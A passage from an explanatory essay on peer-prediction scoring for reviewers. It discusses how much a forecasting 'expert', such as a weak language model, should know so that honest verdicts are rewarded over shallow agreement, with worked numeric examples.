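Qiu and colleagues raise this problem in their slides, and again propose a large and diverse group, so that nobody can be sure that she is the only one who knows something. This makes the reward for reporting it positive, but the reward can still be small. Suppose half of all papers contain a hidden flaw, one reviewer in ten would find it, and everyone else says "good". A reviewer who found the flaw gains an average of 0.024 per colleague by reporting it instead of saying "good". If only one reviewer in a hundred would find it, she gains 0.002 per colleague. Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't change these averages, and the errors in a real expert's forecasts could easily be larger than these gains. Adding people who are likely to find the same flaws does help.

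### How much the expert should know

Shallow agreement calls for an expert who knows more, while rewarding an honest source calls for one who knows less. In the paper example, with Bob and Chloe either reporting honestly or following the title, Chloe's report improves the forecast of Bob's by these amounts:

| What the expert knows about the paper | Honest verdicts | Verdicts based on the title |
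|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.066 | 0.693 |
| Its title | 0.066 | 0 |
| Its title, and her own verdict on it | 0.034 | 0 |
| Its title, and whether it is good | 0 | 0 |

The best expert has all the information that takes little effort to find and none that takes a lot. A weak language model lacks the information that takes a lot of effort, and it often made the better expert in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. But it may also lack some of the easy information. An organiser can add this to the prompts for both forecasts, as Lu and colleagues do with the synopsis. For an exam question, the organiser might include a mediocre model's answer, so that participants are rewarded only for what they add to it.

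Information that takes little effort to get is seldom as easy to separate from the rest as a paper's title is. Reviewers' impressions of the writing are noisy, so an expert with only one impression of her own can't fully infer theirs. This may be why one run of a language model didn't account for everything that two others shared. More runs should account for more of it. But if the low-effort signal is also a good guide to the truth, filtering it out also removes much of what honest reviewers have in common.

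An expert who knows the truth can even reverse the incentive. Suppose reviewers judge four papers in five correctly, but the same papers fool all of them. An expert who knows whether a paper is good, but not whether it is one of the misleading ones, gives Bob a 0.8 chance of being right. Once the expert sees Chloe's verdict, she knows for certain what Bob will say, which improves her forecast by 0.50 on average. All of that payment rewards Chloe for revealing a mistake that the reviewers share, and a reviewer who saw through a misleading paper would lose by admitting it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method would fail in this way if language models became much better than people at the task, because once the requester knows the right label, any remaining agreement between two workers comes from their errors.
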